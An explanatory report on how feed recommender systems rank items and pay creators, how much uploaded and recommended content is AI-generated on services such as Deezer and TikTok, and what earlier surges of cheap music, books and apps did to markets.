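# Recommender Systems and Creator Incentives When Content Is Nearly Free to Make

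## How a feed chooses what to show and how creators are paid

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees in a feed, a playlist or a list of suggestions. Recommender systems run Instagram's Explore page, the "For You" feeds of TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), YouTube's home page and the suggestions in online shops. A creator is anyone who uploads work to a platform for money or attention, whether the work is made by hand or with AI. The recommender system largely determines how many strangers come across a creator's song or video.

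Companies designed most recommender systems and creator payment rules when a song or video took days to make and a book took months. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video on request, has removed much of that labour, so far more people can upload far more. This affects both the software that picks items for a feed and the payment rules that turn views into income.

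### From upload to candidate

Suppose somebody with no followers uploads a five-minute video about tides. The platform checks it against its rules, usually one set for what may stay on the site and a stricter set for what the feed may recommend. TikTok described this split in a report to California's attorney general. A video that fails the stricter standard can stay online without appearing in the For You feed, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry from a site that monitors platforms' policies.

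Some platforms also filter out items before considering any particular user. Pinterest, where people save images to themed boards, holds hundreds of billions of items. Its engineers Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *PinEqualizer* that indexing and testing every new upload is infeasible, so their software predicts which new items are most promising and sets the rest aside.

Suppose the tide video gets through. When a user opens the app, the software has to fill the screen at once, and on Instagram it chooses from billions of photos and videos. Scoring them all carefully for one person would take far too long, so the software works in stages, each with fewer items and a model that needs more computation. Meta (2023), which owns Instagram, explained how this works on Explore. The first stage, retrieval, uses two neural networks. One turns what the platform knows about the user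 into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each item. Training moves a user's list close to the lists of items that the user went on to like or click, so the software can find candidates by looking for the nearest items. This is quick because the software can compute the items' numbers in advance. It is also rough, because the model cannot use data that combine the user and the item, such as how often this person has watched this creator, which Meta's engineers say are usually the most powerful data.

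Instagram Explore retrieves up to 1,500 candidates, a light ranking model cuts them to 100, and a heavier model puts those in order, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026). The platform has billions of posts, so retrieval eliminates nearly all of them before the heavier model can score them. X also removes duplicates, old posts and anything the user has already seen before it scores the rest, according to the notes to its public code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, counts a few thousand candidates, 50 selected posts and 35 in the feed. X selects 15 extra posts because a final check for things like spam and violence removes some after ranking.

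### The score

The heavy model's output goes into a formula, and most large feeds use something of this shape:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a is an action the user might take, such as liking, replying or pressing "not interested". P(a | u, i) is the model's estimate of the probability that user u takes action a on seeing item i. The company picks the weight wₐ, which sets how much the action counts and is negative for blocking or reporting. Σ means adding up weight times probability for every action.

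The actions are all forms of engagement, meaning things users do with an item that a platform can record, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, shares and purchases. Explore's models predict, for example, whether a user will watch more than 95% of a video, follow its author or reuse its soundtrack. The *optimisation target* is the quantity that engineers build a recommender system to maximise, and in this formula the weights define it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that ranking by the probability of these actions may or may not produce anything of value to the people involved.

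A small example shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives X's weights from August 2026: roughly 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for a share by copying the post's link. In the example, the tide video and a clip of a dog on a skateboard compete for the same place in one person's feed. The probabilities below are invented, the weights for likes and replies are X's, and only the weight for a copied link changes.

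| Video | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copies link) | Score with link weight 20 | Score with link weight 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog on skateboard | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Tides | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.19 | 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.10 |

At X's real weight for copying a link, the tide video ranks first, mostly because of the 0.6% chance that the viewer copies its link. Lowering only that weight to 5 puts the dog video first, and the two tie at 7.5.

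JOPR explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities of actions such as liking or reporting a post. The formula never counts the likes or reports the post has already received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which spread after the August release, is therefore wrong. It came from comparing the report weight of −234 with the like weight of 0.5. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to move the score.

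Meta's staff tune the weights partly by experiment. They pick a goal, limit how far other measures may fall, and let software search through the settings, which can take more than a month. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) works out a more principled method, in which an action's weight depends on how faithfully the action tracks what users value and how noisy the model's prediction of it is. Platforms adjust the weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. On X, a reply carried 27 times the weight of a retweet in 2023, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026 the ratio was 5. Mick, who follows each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went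 from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by about the start of December, and that the weight of a like rose to 0.708. What a creator learns about the weights may therefore be out of date within weeks.

Platforms adjust the sorted list before showing it as a feed. Meta applies rules such as never showing the same author twice in a row, and pushes down posts that may be harmful. X reduces the score of each further post by the same author. JOPR finds that the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and that no post keeps less than 25%. This makes posting twenty times a day less effective, but the discount applies per account and doesn't stop a person from opening more accounts.

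### The trouble with being new

All of this suits items with a history. An item's past engagement predicts its future engagement very well, so a model learns to rely on it. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that ranking models therefore tend to underestimate engagement for new items and overestimate it for old ones. The tide video has no usage data yet, and ranking such an item is called the cold-start problem.

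Software can compare a video's pictures and words with those of videos the user has liked. This reveals more about the video's subject than its quality, so platforms also give it trial exposure, showing it to some people and watching what they do. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, describe the usual arrangement on video platforms with made-up but plausible numbers: about a hundred viewers see the item, and if it beats the average for its kind, about five hundred more do, with larger rounds to follow if it keeps doing well. X's August code could lift one little-seen post by a small account to around sixteenth place in a feed. Mick reports that the limit for such accounts is now 50,000 followers, and that the post is shown only to people who read its language.

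Feeds test new uploads by showing them to some viewers. Most of these items turn out not to be worth the viewers' time, and the time wasted grows with the number of uploads.

### Where the money comes from

Creators earn in four main ways, and the feed matters differently in each.

On services that are free to watch, the platform sells advertising and shares the revenue with creators. Zou and Xu report that creators of long YouTube videos receive 55% of the net advertising revenue. More views bring more ads and therefore more money, but views are very unevenly spread. Zou and Xu cite a 2018 analysis by Mathias Bärtl, done years before people could generate videos with AI, in which the top 3% of YouTube channels took more than 85% of all views, and about 96.5% of those trying to live on advertising could not reach the US poverty line.

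Subscription services work from a revenue pool, which is a fixed sum, or a fixed share of income, that the service divides among creators according to usage. Music streaming pays this way, and so does Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library for e-books. One creator's income there depends on everyone else's plays as well as their own. (Free platforms have tried pools too: TikTok set up a fixed 200-million-dollar fund for American creators in 2020 and split it by views.)

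Others sell individual copies, as is mostly the case with self-published books, paid apps and stock photographs. A view earns the seller nothing unless somebody buys, so the feed or search page serves as a shop window, and the hard part is getting a stranger to pay.

Finally, a creator can use the platform only to gather an audience, and earn money elsewhere from courses, paid newsletters, memberships, commissions or concert tickets. To such a creator, a thousand people who know their name may be worth more than a million who scrolled past. This is the one model in which the platform's payment rules hardly matter, though its ranking still matters.

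### What "nearly free" means

In the autumn of 2026, a new way of making explainer videos spread quickly. A person asks a language model to write a program that draws every frame, and running the program produces the video. The trend started with Claude Opus 5.5. Zou's team has made short videos professionally for more than ten years. A five-minute science video built on motion graphics used to take them five days, because they made the effects frame by frame in After Effects and edited them together in another program. Now they finish three to five videos a day, fifteen to twenty-five times the old rate, and Zou checks each one.

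This is one team's account of its own work, and the ratios will differ for songs or book covers, but it is concrete enough to support a definition. Production is nearly free when making one more item costs so little that the cost no longer limits how many a person uploads. Someone still has to pay for the model and do the work.

Making a good item takes longer than just making another one, though, and Zou and Xu give figures for both. If the team drops its quality checks and asks only that a video look good, it can make twenty a day, a hundred times the old rate. That is 24 minutes per video in an eight-hour day. A video Zou is prepared to answer for takes between an hour and a half and two hours and forty minutes, or four to seven times as long. If checking took as long in the past as it does now, skipping it would have saved only an hour or two out of five days, too little to justify the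 embarrassment of a bad video, but now it saves most of the work.

Even a carefully checked video can be dull. Zou and Xu argue that work worth watching for its own sake needs people with something to express, and that better tools do not produce more of them. They also think AI cannot yet decide for a producer what to say, a judgment that is based on experience and could soon be out of date.

Attention cannot grow nearly as much as uploads can. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Zou and Xu take up. He reasoned that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so the more information there is, the harder it becomes to spread that attention well. A platform's attention budget is the total time its users have to give to viewing, listening or reading. It can grow a little, as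 new users join or old ones stay longer. Suppose a platform has a million users who each watch for an hour a day, and creators upload 20,000 new videos a day. If all the viewing went to new videos, each would get 50 hours on average. If every creator sped up fifteenfold, the low end of what Zou's team managed, the average would fall to three hours and twenty minutes. Each user would have to watch for fifteen hours a day to bring it back to 50 hours.

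## How much of what is uploaded, recommended and played is made by AI

AI-generated content is text, images, sound or video produced mainly by a model. Its share of a platform can mean its share of uploads, of recommendations, or of what people play or watch. These shares can differ widely. On the music service Deezer, AI-generated songs make up around half of new uploads on the busiest days and at most 3% of plays. One new TikTok account was shown AI-generated videos more than half the time, but that figure doesn't measure their share of TikTok's uploads or viewing time.

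### Uploads to Deezer

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has used its own software to detect AI-generated music since January 2025 and publishes the results every few months. It counts only tracks that a generator such as Suno or Udio produced entirely. Under the definition in Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), a song written by a singer with an AI-made drum track normally isn't counted.

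Deezer received about 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025 (Music Business Worldwide, *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*). The number had doubled by that April (Deezer, *18% of all new music uploaded to streaming is fully AI-generated*, 2025) and reached 90,000 in June 2026 (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). The table adds the figures Deezer gave in between. Its last column is calculated from those figures. For example, if 75,000 AI tracks are 44% of daily uploads, the total is about 170,000, which leaves about 95,000 other tracks.

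| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

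September looks odd, but 30,000 is a round number, and if the true figure was nearer 35,000, the last column would read 90,000. Allowing for that, the number of other tracks hardly changed while total uploads grew by about 70%, so nearly all the growth came from AI. These figures show no sign of crowd-out, a fall in the output or number of creators who work without AI. But the evidence is weak because "other" includes AI-assisted songs, which could be multiplying while wholly handmade ones decline.

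It is unclear whether the growth has continued since June. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement of 13 October, repeats the July release's figures of nearly 90,000 a day and over 50% on peak days in almost the same words, so this may not be a new count. It also gives a total of 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Deezer tagged 13.4 million in 2025, and the daily figures imply about 19 million more in the first eight months of 2026, which leaves about ten million unexplained. Perhaps the software also found tracks that were in the catalogue before 2025.

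### Plays on Deezer

Most AI-generated tracks never get a single play. Deezer (2025) put AI-generated tracks' share of all streams at about 0.5% in November 2025, and the company gave a range of 1% to 3% in April 2026 and again in October. Deezer also judged up to 85% of the 2025 streams of such tracks to be fraudulent. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

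AI-generated tracks make up 44% of uploads but only 1–3% of plays, which does not show that few people want AI music. Uploads are all new, while plays are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of recordings that people already know. A new song by a human band also gets few plays compared with the rest of the catalogue. A fair test would compare AI-generated tracks with other tracks uploaded in the same months.

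Deezer also keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and says this is why the share is low. Listeners can still reach these tracks by searching or following a link. The 1–3% is therefore AI music's share on a service that doesn't promote it, and demand could be much higher. To measure demand, a service would have to give AI-generated and other new songs the same trial exposure and compare how often people finished or saved them.

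The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI-generated bands draw millions of streams on Spotify, where listeners aren't told how the music was made. Some AI music can therefore find an audience, but this doesn't show what share of listening it accounts for. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

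The 57% figure measures how many people have come across AI music, so it can be high even when a very small share of tracks is AI-generated. If each newcomer brought 500 songs and the AI-generated ones were scattered among them at random, one AI-generated song in 600 would be enough for 57% of newcomers to have at least one.

Surveys point towards falling interest in AI music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by Luminate, an entertainment data company, in which some people went from a positive to a negative view of it within about six months, while around a third were indifferent. Survey answers may not predict what people play, because listeners often can't tell which music is AI-generated. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos, working for Deezer, played 9,000 people three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and asked which were AI-generated;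 97% failed. If passing meant getting all three right, random guessing would have given a pass rate of 12.5%, so the participants did worse than chance and must have been misled in the same direction.

### What TikTok, YouTube and Instagram show people

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, staff at Kapwing, a company that sells online video tools, opened a new TikTok account and judged the first 500 videos in its For You feed by eye. They classed 294 of them (59%) as "AI slop", a common name for mass-produced, low-quality AI-generated content. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* gives the result of an earlier run of the same test on YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, where the company counted 104 out of 500 (21%).

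The YouTube test was done by October 2025 and the TikTok test by May 2026, so some of the threefold difference may come from the gap of about seven months. Kapwing's "slop" label is also misleading. Its staff counted any video with obvious AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations with clearly AI-written scripts and AI voices. That would include a careful AI animation but miss a convincing fake, so the 59% is closer to the share of videos that are visibly AI-generated.

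The bigger weakness is that all 500 videos came from one account. TikTok adjusts a feed to what the user does, and anyone who wants to judge a video has to watch some of it. If Kapwing's tester spent longer on doubtful videos, TikTok may have shown more of them. The usual formula gives a sampling error of four percentage points for 500 videos, but it assumes independent draws, so it would understate the uncertainty here. The sample also covers a short period of viewing. The 100 TikTok users who donated their viewing histories for *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, averaged 332 videos a day, so Kapwing's test covers about a day and a half.

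Researchers who use artificial accounts for other purposes give the same warning. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, cautions that fresh accounts may not show how the system treats people with a longer history. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) treats its results as an upper bound on what TikTok can serve to accounts that follow simple rules. Kapwing's result can't be treated as an upper bound for AI-generated videos, because a person who enjoys them could end up with a higher share than its tester saw.

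In a larger sample, separate from the one behind the 59% figure, Kapwing checked 10,742 videos by hand from the pages that TikTok shows for popular hashtags in 20 categories. The share of AI slop was 57.4% for children's videos, 35.0% for science and education, 33.8% for health and 33.5% for history, but only 1.6% for fitness, 1.5% for music and 1.3% for fashion. Under one hashtag for children's cartoons, 97 of 100 videos were slop. A single average for TikTok would mean little because it would depend mostly on how many videos Kapwing took from each category, and it took 2,000 from the children's category alone.

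*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an independent audit for the foundation-funded research group AI Forensics, gives a lower figure for an earlier date. The researchers studied search results instead of feeds because a feed depends so heavily on the user's behaviour. In June 2025 they collected the top 30 results for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, using accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two coders labelled every post without seeing the platform's AI labels.

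On TikTok, 183 of 720 results (25%) contained AI-generated imagery in the first round and 161 of 690 (23%) did ten days later. On Instagram, the study's table lists 19 of 690 (just under 3%), although its text gives 4.9%. The study suggests that Instagram's figure would have been higher if it had covered only Reels, the platform's short videos.

In both the audit and Kapwing's hashtag survey, the share of videos made by AI varied widely by topic. For history, it was 18% to 40% in the audit, depending on the country and date, and 33.5% in Kapwing's survey. For health, it was 3% to 17% in the audit and 33.8% in Kapwing's survey eleven months later. AI health videos may have become much more common in between, but the two teams used different hashtags and definitions, so the size of any increase is uncertain.

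For *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reporters played videos from popular children's channels and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos by hand and checked with an AI detector. In one session, which followed a CoComelon nursery-rhyme video, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The article gives no figures for the other sessions, so this result shows what a small child can be recommended but not what is typical.

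Being shown a video is also different from watching it, since a feed starts the next video by itself and a viewer may leave after a second. Kapwing's study of YouTube channels comes closer to measuring what people watch. Among the 100 top trending channels in each country, it counted nine AI slop channels in the United States, 11 in South Korea and 20 in Pakistan. The South Korean ones had 8.45 billion views between them. People evidently watch some of this material, or at least let it play, but its share of all views can't be calculated without the total for all channels.

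### How far to trust the counts

All these shares rest on somebody, or some software, deciding which items are AI-generated. Two kinds of error affect the result. If p is the true share of AI-generated items, s the fraction of them that a detector catches, and f the fraction of human-made items that it wrongly flags, then

measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Deezer's software looks for traces, usually inaudible, that music generators leave in the audio. The company says the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. AI-generated text is much harder to detect. *Science or Slop?* (2026) tested detectors on scientific papers, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written papers, a detector called Binoculars caught only 24% of the AI-generated ones. The formula gives very different results for these two sets of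 error rates.

| True AI share | Share Deezer's software would report | Share Binoculars would report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 14.5% |

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can estimate the true share of AI text as p = (measured share − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of AI text the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate. For Binoculars, s − f is 0.19, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes an error of more than five points in the estimate. A better method in the same study, based only on references between a paper's sections, caught 65% at the same false-alarm rate. But counts of AI text among new books, for example, need careful correction before they mean much.

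Deezer's upload series is more reliable than the others. The detector's error rates come from Deezer itself, which has sold the detector to others since January 2026 and so has an interest in reporting low ones. Still, the most likely error is missing songs from a generator the detector hasn't yet learned to recognize, which would make the true AI share higher. For some questions, though, even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. Among newcomers with 500 human-made songs each, one wrong flag per 10,000 songs would give about 5% of them at least one false hit, so a few points of the 57% could be mistakes.

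For video, Stanusch and colleagues concluded that no automatic tool detected AI-made content reliably enough, because clips are often blurry and people mix material from many sources. Their two coders disagreed on about 10% of posts at first and about 4% after discussing the rules. That is good agreement, but both coders could have missed the same fakes. Platforms' own labels are a worse measure, because only about half the TikTok videos that the coders identified as AI-made carried one. Counting labels would have given roughly 12% where the coders found 25%. Kapwing cites a figure of 1.3 billion videos labelled by TikTok by November 2025, which is therefore better read as a minimum.

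How a study counts work made partly with AI can change its result as much as the detector does. In the AI Forensics audit, 60 of the 183 AI videos in the first round combined AI-generated and other footage. Leaving those out would lower TikTok's share from 25% to 17%. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how viewers see credits on AI content, counts any post that a person created or modified with generative AI, even in part. By that standard, Deezer's figures would rise, perhaps by a lot, since musicians can use AI for mixing or a backing vocal without generating the whole song.

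Zou's explainer videos, which are drawn by AI-written code, would be hard to classify under any of these rules. A reviewer looking for the warped hands and misspelled signs that image generators produce might well label them human-made.

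## Earlier surges of cheap supply in music, self-published books and mobile apps

The supply of music, self-published books and mobile apps surged before generative AI, and economists measured the effect on listeners, readers and app users. The number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, as recording software and online distribution replaced much of the work of studios, factories and shops. Self-published books multiplied after Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader, and by 2014 thousands of new apps were reaching Google's app store every week. Most of this research deals with usage-based quality, which is measured by an item's sales, plays, downloads or number of ratings rather than by critical judgment.

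### Music

A record company used to spend heavily before it learned whether anyone liked an album. Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, cites industry figures of about $200,000 to record a new pop act and $300,000 to promote it. Perhaps one release in ten earned enough to cover the losses on the rest. By 2010 a musician could make a recording with a few hundred dollars' worth of software, and the number of releases rose even though piracy was cutting the industry's income.

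Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, explain why the extra releases could be valuable. Before a release, a label can only estimate what it will earn:

estimated revenue = true revenue + error

A label releases music if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, so when costs fall, it also releases music that it expects to earn less. If its estimates were always right, every extra release would earn less than anything it would have released before, and listeners would gain little. In reality the estimates are often far off, so some music that looked unpromising turns out to be a hit.

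Economists had already credited the internet with another benefit, access to obscure items that shops had no room for. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith estimated that this access was worth about $1 billion to American book buyers in 2000. But shops leave out the items they know sell badly, so each one adds little. Aguiar and Waldfogel compared the two benefits for the same number of added songs.

They had sales figures for nearly four million digital tracks in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries, and based their main estimates on 2011. They first worked out each song's appeal, δ, from its market share:

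δⱼ = ln(sⱼ) − ln(s₀) − σ × ln(sⱼ / (1 − s₀))

Here sⱼ is song j's share of all the purchases people could have made, counting one per person per month, and s₀ is the share of those possible purchases that people did not make. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much songs replace one another. When σ is near 1, a new song mostly takes sales from other songs, and when σ is near 0, it mostly adds to total sales. The preferred estimate of σ was 0.75.

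Next they had to estimate which songs labels would have turned down if costs had stayed high. They measured how the appeal of 2010 releases related to the label's identity and to things a label knows in advance, such as the artist's past sales and genre. They then used the result to predict the appeal of 2011 releases. The predictions accounted for 32% of the variation in appeal.

Finally, they removed two-thirds of 2011's new songs, about 90,000, from an American market of over two million and calculated the loss of consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Removing the songs with the lowest predictions cost listeners $10.09 million, almost 20 times the $0.51 million they lost when the songs that actually sold worst were removed.

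Even with forecasts this accurate, a label would miss many hits. If appeal and forecast errors both follow bell curves, a label that releases only the third of its songs with the highest forecasts rejects about a quarter of the songs in the top 10% by appeal and about a tenth of those in the top 1%.

The factor of 20 depends on how well labels can forecast. It barely changes with σ, but it falls below 8 if the forecasts explain 43% of the variation. Labels may well forecast better than a statistical model of past sales, because their staff can listen to the songs, so the true factor may well be lower.

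Comparing equal numbers of songs gives a different result from comparing totals. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that all the extra songs released since 2000 brought a benefit of about $43 million in 2011, a year when Americans bought $7 billion of recorded music. Losing every track outside the 100,000 most popular would have cost listeners $86 million. Unlimited shelf space was therefore worth more in total, because it covered far more songs.

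Their model leaves out the effort of finding songs, so an extra song can never do harm in it. In practice somebody had to find the hits. Radio had done much of this work, but a pop station could add only three or four songs a week. Waldfogel reports that among artists with an album in the weekly top 25 of *Billboard* magazine's sales chart, 60% had substantial radio play in 1991 and about 30% in 2010. Internet radio and online critics took over part of the job. Last.fm, an early recommender system, built personal stations around the music a listener already liked. In 2006 only 33 of the 183 artists in its weekly song charts also appeared in *Billboard*'s chart of radio play. Metacritic, a website that combines reviews, covered 222 albums in 2000 and 835 in 2010.

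Arcade Fire's *The Suburbs* came out on an independent label in 2010 and never reached *Billboard*'s list of the 75 most-played songs on radio, but it sold half a million copies and won the Grammy award for best album. Artists on independent labels made up 13% of the artists in *Billboard*'s top 200 in 2001 and 35% in 2010. How much independents gained is open to dispute, because the market research firm Nielsen, which credited records to whichever company distributed them, reported that independents' share of sales held steady at about 15%.

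Sales also became less concentrated. The top 200 album chart featured 661 artists in 2000 and 1,018 in 2010. Waldfogel had to estimate album sales from chart positions, and the market was shrinking, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

### Self-published books

The Kindle store let anybody publish an e-book without an agent or a publisher. Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), in *Storming the gatekeepers*, found that the number of self-published works had grown by almost 300% since 2006 and that they outnumbered traditionally published ones. Peukert and Reimers (2018), in *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, report that the number of new books almost doubled after self-publishing platforms appeared.

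Nobody had systematic figures for e-book sales, so Waldfogel and Reimers combined bestseller lists with sales data for printed books and their own estimates for e-books. Books that were originally self-published first reached the lists in 2011. By 2013 they made up a tenth of both listings and estimated sales, and almost a third in romance. These books succeeded without a publisher's prior approval, which fits the argument that nobody can reliably predict success.

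Waldfogel and Reimers also estimated that readers gained $2–3 billion a year from cheaper e-books, as prices fell by 10–15% in four years. This estimate doesn't include the value of having more books to choose from, so it isn't comparable with the figures for extra songs.

With self-publishing, readers chose among finished books instead of publishers choosing among manuscripts, and bestseller lists made readers' choices visible to others. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) cites later research by Peukert and Reimers, which found that many self-published books became bestsellers.

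Bestseller lists show little about how sales are spread among lower-ranked books, so these data can't establish whether book sales as a whole became less concentrated. Book sales were fairly spread out to begin with. Aguiar and Waldfogel note that books outside the top 100,000 made up about 40% of sales in 2000, while tracks outside the top 100,000 made up under 5% of music sales in their data.

*From Publishers to Self-Publishing* (2016) argues that a possible over-supply of books made searching harder, and that the main risk in the market changed from too few books to buyers not knowing which ones were good. The paper does not measure the size of these effects.

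### Games on Google Play

The best measurement of that cost comes from mobile apps. *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2021) studies a change to Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. On 17 March 2014, Google replaced its six categories of games with 18 and left the categories for other apps unchanged, so Ershov could compare games with other apps before and after the change. The data cover 2.6 million apps from 2012 to 2014.

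Categories mattered because the store's search worked badly and 58% of Android users in one survey said they found apps by general browsing. Within a category, people saw a bestseller list and some featured apps picked by editors or software. Other apps were hard to find.

Google split its Card & Casino category in two. There were three times as many card games as casino games, so after the split the casino games competed with far fewer games for places on the lists, though the games themselves were the same. Their downloads rose far more than those of the card games, and the same happened with action and arcade games. Across all games, 1% more apps in a category meant 0.65% fewer downloads for each app. Economists use the term "congestion" for the loss to users when extra items make good ones harder to find.

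Developers released about 34% more new games, relative to other apps, because games had become easier to find. The average rating of new games fell by 0.06 stars out of five. Ratings fell more among the worst-rated games than among the best, which suggests that weaker games joined the store rather than that all developers took less care.

Ershov separated the gain from variety and the loss from congestion by using a demand model similar to Aguiar and Waldfogel's, with an added term that lowers each app's appeal as its category fills up. This let him change the number of games and the amount of crowding separately. Developers had released 146,688 games since the redesign, and he calculated from the 34% estimate that 37,219 of them would not have been released without it. He removed that many at random and calculated the store's value to users. He then put the games back but held crowding at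 its lower level, and took the increase in value as the gain from variety. Finally, he let crowding rise to its real level and took the resulting drop as the loss from congestion. He calculated the other effects in a similar way.

| Effect of the redesign | Cents per user per month |
| --- | --- |
| Clearer category names | +1.6 |
| Fewer games per category, before new ones arrived | +2.5 |
| More games to choose from | +8.7 |
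| Crowding caused by the extra games | −3.7 |
| Lower quality of new games | −0.6 |
| Total | +8.5 |

Congestion cancelled a little over 40% of the gain from variety. The published version, *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2024), also gives 40%. The dollar estimates are less consistent. The 2021 version put the total gain for American users at nearly $100 million a year after congestion, while the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024), gives nearly $70 million before congestion.

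The first two rows of the table are direct gains from Google's redesign, which made games easier to find. A technology that only made items cheaper to produce would have the other three effects but not those gains, and on these figures it would leave users 4.4 cents better off instead of 8.5.

Even that gain depends on how good the new items are. In the 2021 model, having N equally appealing games in a category multiplies its value by N^0.29 because of variety and divides it by N^0.39 because of crowding. Doubling the number of equally appealing games would therefore make the category about 7% less valuable. Users still gained from the new games of 2014, presumably because these drew more downloads on average than the games already in the store, which included years of forgotten titles.

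These figures come from a store with poor search and no strong personalized recommendations. Ershov told the American Economic Association that platforms can reduce congestion by predicting what each user wants, and the association thinks better design has probably eased the problem since. The redesign had mixed effects on concentration. The largest download gains went to kinds of game that had never had a category, but also to older, already successful games, which were the most likely to fill the new bestseller lists.

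The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, was something like the opposite experiment because it made apps more costly to run and less profitable. It required developers to ask permission before using people's data, for example to target advertising, and to let people see, correct or erase it, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half. In their model, consumer surplus and total app use eventually fall by about a third.

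A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control group, so other changes in the Play Store around that time could explain many of the exits. Ershov could use non-game apps as a comparison, which makes his estimates more convincing. If the one-third loss is even roughly right, though, some of the apps that developers never made would have been popular, as Aguiar and Waldfogel's argument predicts.

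### What the surges had in common

| Surge | What became easier | Growth in new items | What sorted them | Effect on sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music, 2000s | Recording, promoting and distributing | Tripled in eight years | Less radio, more internet radio and critics | Less concentrated |
| Self-published books, from 2006 | Getting into a shop | Almost 300% in under ten years | Readers' purchases, bestseller lists | A tenth of bestseller sales went to self-published books by 2013 |
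| Android games, 2014 | Being found | 34% | Categories, bestseller lists, featured apps | Gains for both niche and established games |

Some writers conclude from such cases that a flood of new work does little harm. In *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'*, Slater and Sinnreich (2025) respond to Vince Chhabria, an American judge who warned in June 2025 that AI-generated books could ruin the market for existing ones. They point out that publishers feared paperbacks, film studios feared videotape and a musicians' union feared synthesisers, and that each industry later grew. They also cite an estimate by Will Page, formerly Spotify's chief economist, that more music came out on any one day in 2025 than in all of 1989, while the market value of many old song catalogues has risen.

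The catalogues are good evidence about songs that already had an audience, but they provide little evidence about new songwriters, whom listeners first have to find. Similarly, a judge weighing harm to existing books is asking a narrower question than what happens to future creators. The earlier surges were also slower. Music releases took eight years to triple, which gave listeners and critics time to build new ways of finding music, whereas AI-generated uploads to Deezer grew ninefold in a year and a half.

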